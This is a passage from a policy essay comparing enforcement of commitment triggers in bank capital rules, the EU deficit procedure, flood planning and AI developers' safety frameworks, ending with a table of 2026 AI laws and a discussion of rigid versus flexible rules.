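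This escape clause is much tighter than the ones AI developers wrote for themselves. Closure is the default, and anyone who wants a delay has to justify it again every three months. The FDIC has a good reason to refuse a delay, since its fund pays if a bank closes too late. But state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System lack this check, because the FDIC is both their federal supervisor and their insurer.

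The financial crisis was the rule's first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first being classed as undercapitalized, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that the rule may have reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

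GAO's main explanation was that capital is a lagging indicator. Borrowers stop paying first, and capital falls later, when the bank records the losses. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2 percent of assets at the banks that later failed, compared with 1 percent at healthy ones. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010.

The supervisors had put more than four-fifths of 252 failed banks on watch lists in the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. In many cases they then took no enforcement action, or took it only in the final days before the bank failed or reached the capital trigger.

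GAO's findings are therefore stronger evidence against the indicator than against the fixed response. Supervisors often delayed while the law left them a choice. Once capital had fallen far enough, the law gave state officials a procedure for closing banks, often despite heavy pressure to wait. The loss figures also leave out banks that avoided the trigger by keeping extra capital, which FDIC officials said was common.

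In 2013 supervisors raised the capital ratios, as GAO had suggested, but by June 2015 they still had not added a trigger based on anything other than capital. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, and GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures, Here's Our Roadmap* notes that both had strong capital the year before. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that supervisors had identified problems at the two banks as early as 2018 but had issued no enforcement actions. GAO has since recommended that Congress consider requiring triggers not based on capital.

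In August 2026, two of the supervisors told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they may look, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). This could direct more attention to bad loans and cash shortages, or less to weak management, which is often an early sign of trouble. The capital trigger is still in use. The Federal Reserve used it against Small Business Bank in July, according to *Fed warns that Kansas bank 'significantly undercapitalized'* (Campbell, 2026).

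### Determination by an outside body

The FDIC's agreement matters because its interests differ from the supervisor's. The European Union also separated the body that assesses a breach from the one that acts on it, but it gave the final decision to governments that might need leniency themselves.

Countries that share the euro promised to keep their budget deficits to 3 percent of gross domestic product and their debts to 60 percent. The European Commission, the EU's executive, examines their budgets and recommends action. The Council, made up of the member states' finance ministers, decides whether a deficit is excessive, what the country must do and, eventually, whether to fine it. As *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* recounts, the Commission began this process for Germany with a report in November 2002 and for France with one in April 2003.

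The Council found the German and French deficits excessive and told both countries to correct them. Later in 2003 the Commission concluded that neither had done enough and asked the Council to give them formal notice, the last step before sanctions. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's.

On 25 November 2003 the Commission's proposals failed to get the required majority, and ministers adopted a weaker text instead. According to Mondaq's *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France*, they welcomed the two countries' public commitment to bring their deficits below 3 percent in 2005 and suspended the proceedings in the meantime.

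The Commission sued and won only in part, according to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004). On 13 July 2004 the court annulled the text that had suspended the procedures. Agence Europe's *Court cancels text suspending excessive deficit procedure against Germany and France* (2004) reports that ministers had no right to set the rules aside and follow an "alternative procedure". But the court dismissed as inadmissible the Commission's other claim, which challenged the Council's failure to give notice.

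The court could therefore stop ministers from inventing a procedure, but its ruling did not make them use the existing one. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels research centre, told VOA that "it is the council that has the last word" on fines. By the time of the ruling, both countries were heading for a third year above the limit, according to The Irish Times' *EU court annuls decision to suspend budget pact*.

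In June 2005 the Council loosened the procedure by amending its regulation, but kept the 3 and 60 percent limits. A country slightly over the deficit limit could now cite any year in which its economy shrank, or a long period of very slow growth, as an excuse. Previously it had generally needed a 2 percent fall in output. The Commission also had to consider other factors, including research spending and pension reform. Countries got six months instead of four to act on a recommendation, and the Council could more easily allow an extra year to correct a deficit.

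Loosening the rule was partly an honest update. Cutting spending in a slump can deepen the slump, and the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, had called the pact "stupid" in 2002 because it was so rigid. The reform also set stricter expectations for governments in good years. But ministers loosened the rule only after the euro's two largest economies had broken it, and those two countries stood to gain. Unlike the abeyance of 2003, which was simply delay, the reform looks like a redefinition with some good reasons behind it.

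In 2011 the EU reversed the default for fines on euro countries, so that a fine the Commission proposes takes effect unless a large majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. Yet in 2016, after Spain and Portugal missed their targets, the Commission proposed cancelling their fines. An outside body can also give in to pressure, particularly if it depends on the governments it judges.

Outside evaluators of AI have less power than the Commission did. METR could assess how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, but Anthropic still made the determination. The company's own draft of a federal law would change this only a little, judging by *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and tell it of any imminent risk within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a federal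 court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent before it could block a model.

That default is the opposite of the one for banks, which must close unless officials justify a delay. A court hearing protects a developer from an arbitrary order, which is a concern when the evidence is ambiguous. But it would put the burden of proof on a department that knows less about the model than the developer does.

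The draft would also let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result, and would not require evaluators to be licensed. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Having the government choose the evaluator would remove much of that incentive, even if the developer still paid.

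### False alarms and missed alarms

Whoever decides whether a trigger has been met will sometimes be wrong, because the indicator is noisy. *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) develops a "trigger-probability" mapping to compare false alarms with missed ones. For each possible trigger value, the mapping gives the chance that the trigger will fire when nothing has changed and the chance that it will not fire when action is due.

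In the harbour town, the council might monitor the highest tide of each year, averaged over several years. This reading would average 1.0 metre if storms are no worse than before, and 1.6 metres if they have become dangerous. Readings would vary by chance around either average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The last column assumes ten independent reviews while storms are no worse than before.

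| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed alarm | Chance of at least one false alarm in ten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| 1.3 m | 7% | 7% | 50% |
| 1.4 m | 2% | 16% | 21% |

The best trigger depends on what each error costs. If a false alarm costs 10 million, a missed alarm costs 40 million and the two conditions are equally likely, the average cost of error at 1.2 metres is

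(16% × 10 + 2% × 40) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.2 million

At 1.4 metres it is

(2% × 10 + 16% × 40) ÷ 2 ≈ 3.3 million

The lower trigger seems much better, but only if the council obeys it. After a few false alarms, councillors may assume the next one is false too. If they ignore half of all alarms, the 1.2-metre trigger starts the work in only 98% × 50% = 49% of the cases where the town needs it and misses 51%. A 1.4-metre trigger that the council always obeyed would miss 16%. The people who set a trigger should therefore consider how often it will fire wrongly, as well as how bad each mistake would be.

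Changing a trigger's value reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better indicator can reduce both. Raso and colleagues tested several indicators for the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre Dutch dam that may need raising if the flood risk grows. The rate of sea-level rise was a very good indicator of faster rise but barely reflected stronger storms. A more robust indicator picked up both, and total costs were lowest with a trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 metres.

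The same indicator could not reliably show that the risk had fallen far enough to justify a smaller, more natural dike. Adding data from four neighbouring gauges helped. Where no trigger value keeps both errors low, Raso and colleagues recommend better monitoring or a plan that does not depend on detecting the change in time. They also regard the choice of value as partly political, because each kind of error harms different people.

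Another remedy is to attach modest responses to sensitive triggers and reserve drastic ones for stronger evidence. The banking law does this by requiring an undercapitalized bank to write a plan, while only a critically undercapitalized one faces closure. Anthropic followed similar logic with ASL-3 when it activated manageable safeguards before it was sure they were needed. This approach would suit much of AI safety, where early tests are ambiguous and a long halt is very expensive. But it works only if the rule still requires the drastic response when the stronger evidence arrives.

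### Money and plans prepared in advance

Preparation makes it cheaper to obey a trigger. In the earlier calculation, the decision-maker expected to bear 6 of the harm from continuing but 12 in costs from stopping. If a fund set up in advance pays 7 of the 12, the decision-maker pays only 5, which is less than the 6 in harm, and will stop out of self-interest.

One function of deposit insurance is to let supervisors close a bank without wiping out its insured depositors, who would otherwise have reason to demand more time. According to GAO, the insurance fund went from holding $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 to a deficit of $20.9 billion at the end of 2009. Regulators still closed another 157 banks in 2010. FDIC officials told GAO that the 90-day rule gives potential buyers time to study a failing bank, which leads to higher bids.

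Byron Shire Council had no fund to compensate owners. Money set aside in 1988, perhaps from a charge on new beachfront buildings, might have made some owners willing to leave. It might also have encouraged people to build there expecting compensation, which is Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain problem. Limiting compensation to people who bought before the rule existed would reduce that incentive.

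A company that holds its own reserve for a pause can spend the money or, as Anthropic did, weaken its promise to be financially ready. Money held by an independent trustee would be harder to divert, although no fund is likely to cover the full cost of a long pause at a leading AI company.

### Scheduled reviews and waiting periods

A fixed review date means somebody has to check the indicator even when nobody wants to know the answer. This worked on the Thames, and the banking law applies the same idea to exceptions by making them expire. But a review does not ensure that anyone acts on the result. Byron's council made a careful survey in 2011 and did nothing with it.

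A waiting period would discourage people from weakening a trigger by redefining it. Those in charge could tighten a trigger immediately, but any weakening would take effect only after a set delay, so people who wanted to loosen it for their own immediate benefit would gain much less. Norway imposes a similar delay on changes to its constitution. One parliament must receive a proposed amendment, and the next one votes on it after an election.

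A six-month waiting period would have delayed Anthropic's security change of May 2025, which came just before the standard first applied. The company would have had to meet the old standard or openly admit that it could not. A waiting period would not have preserved the pause commitment, which Anthropic dropped before it applied, but it would have given critics time to object.

The delay also holds up justified changes. In the harbour town, faster construction raises the correct trigger from 35 to 39 cm when the gauge reads 34 cm and is rising by 1 cm a year. A six-month delay would do no harm, but a two-year delay would make the town start building too early, because the gauge would reach the old trigger after one year. The delay should therefore be longer than the warning officials usually get before a trigger comes due, but not so long that they feel compelled to ignore the delay.

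Zhu notes that California's SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a materially modified framework and a justification for the change. The law does not require a waiting period before the change takes effect, so the public can learn of a weakened framework after it is in force.

### A published list of every change

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Outsiders would then notice a broken promise more often, so a smaller penalty would be enough to deter one.

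Lists may help, but the evidence is limited. Across the eight revisions with an explanation, the share of changes the developer did not clearly announce tended to be lower when the developer had listed more items (rank correlation −0.58, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation between that share and the length of the explanation was weaker, at −0.24. Eight revisions are too few to establish either relationship.

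Zhu also studied one of the five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy. The copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two unclear. However, a marked-up copy does not identify which edits matter, so a developer could hide an important one among hundreds of trivial ones. A useful duty would require developers to publish both the marked-up copy and a list of the material changes.

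Developers would have to keep old versions available as well. Anthropic publishes a list of changes for a separate compliance framework but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list against them. Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without changing its address or version label, and two of those replacements contained material changes.

Even a perfect list will not stop a company from weakening its promises, and it helps only if customers, employees, regulators or voters care enough to respond.

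### Whistleblower protection

Employees can reveal that their employer has hidden a measurement or avoided deciding whether a trigger has been met. This may be valuable in AI, where the most informative evidence is often confidential. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report certain dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

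None of the earlier cases shows how well such protection works for triggers. A protected way to reach someone outside the chain of command might have helped the booster engineers before the Challenger launch, although their data were weak.

Legal protection also does little for employees who have nothing definite to report. An employee has a clear complaint if a company conceals a test result above a numerical limit, but not if they merely disagree with an executive about an ambiguous capability level. Legal protection doesn't help either when a company openly drops a promise that the law never required it to make. Employees who own shares may also hesitate to report something that could lower the shares' value.

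### Commitments shared by competitors

A shared trigger is easier to obey, because a company that stops no longer falls behind a rival that carries on. It also weakens Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

The Lake Mead schedule supports this idea, since no Lower Basin state could avoid its cuts by persuading the others to act first. But the states' 2022 accounting agreement shows that a group can also relax a rule together.

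The deficit procedure had a worse version of the same weakness. A finance minister whose own budget was deteriorating had little reason to set a strict precedent. In 2004 the Council also declined to give Italy the early warning that the Commission had recommended. A shared commitment therefore needs an enforcer outside the group, or at least a default that takes effect when the members fail to agree.

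### What AI law requires in December 2026

AI law now includes some of these protections, mostly those involving disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) compares the new state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

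Illinois's similar law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

According to Zhu, developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months and explain in a changelog how and why each version changed. They must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The code requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk and to hold back a model that does not meet them, but the developers write the criteria and are the first to judge whether a model meets them.

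The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

| Law or accord | Who sets the trigger | Who makes the determination | What it mainly fixes |
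|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Disclosure, and a duty to follow the published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | Disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The developer, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Disclosure and auditing |
| EU code of practice | The developer, within the code's requirements | The developer, with reports to the AI Office | Disclosure and a duty to act on its own criteria |
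| White House accord | Nobody | Nobody | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |

None of the five sets a capability level at which every developer must stop, so none works as the capital levels do for banks. California makes a developer's own trigger harder to ignore because the state can fine a company that breaks its published framework, but the company can amend the framework first. Illinois's yearly audits may expose a poor determination, but often only after the company has released the model.

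This reliance on companies is deliberate. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the Californian approach as letting developers design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. They acknowledge that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate. Until it does, the state will rely more on trusting developers' claims than on checking them.

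### Whether rigid rules lock in early mistakes

The main argument for letting developers set triggers is that governments do not yet know enough to set good ones. Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed.

Banking law justifies the worry, since its triggers still depended on capital in 2023, decades after researchers had pointed out the delay this causes. The deficit procedure shows a different danger. Ministers ignored a rule that many people thought too rigid, and this damaged the rule's authority.

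AI rules may age faster. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In the example in Anthropic's policy, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could reproduce a model that now needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations two years later with

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>

The new model would be just as capable but fall well below the legal threshold. To address this problem, SB 53 directs the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, though the legislature would still have to adopt them.

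A rule can be rigid in some parts and flexible in others. Congress fixed the sequence of responses to a bank's falling capital and the deadline for closing the bank, but left supervisors to set most of the capital ratios by regulation. This let them raise the ratios in 2013 without a new law. They may not set the critical level below 2 percent of assets.

Most of the discretion also allows supervisors to be stricter rather than more lenient. A supervisor may treat a bank in an unsafe condition as if it were in a lower category, but may not treat a weak bank as a strong one. This lets supervisors act quickly on new evidence of danger, while evidence that a rule is too strict has to go through a slower public process. But supervisors do not have to use their power to act early, and GAO found that they had watched banks deteriorate for months.

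An AI law could divide the work in a similar way. Legislators could decide who must determine whether a model can help make a weapon, how soon, and what happens if nobody does. They are badly placed to write the test itself, and any test they chose might be obsolete within a year. The law could leave the tests to a regulator, who would update them as the science improves, with a waiting period for any change that weakens them.

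This would not remove the risk of a bad rule. A regulator might choose poor tests or come to depend on the companies it oversees, and a mistaken halt could cause a developer to lose its lead. These risks are good reasons to begin with modest responses and allow quick appeals, but weaker reasons to let the company that would bear the losses from a halt decide alone whether one is due.
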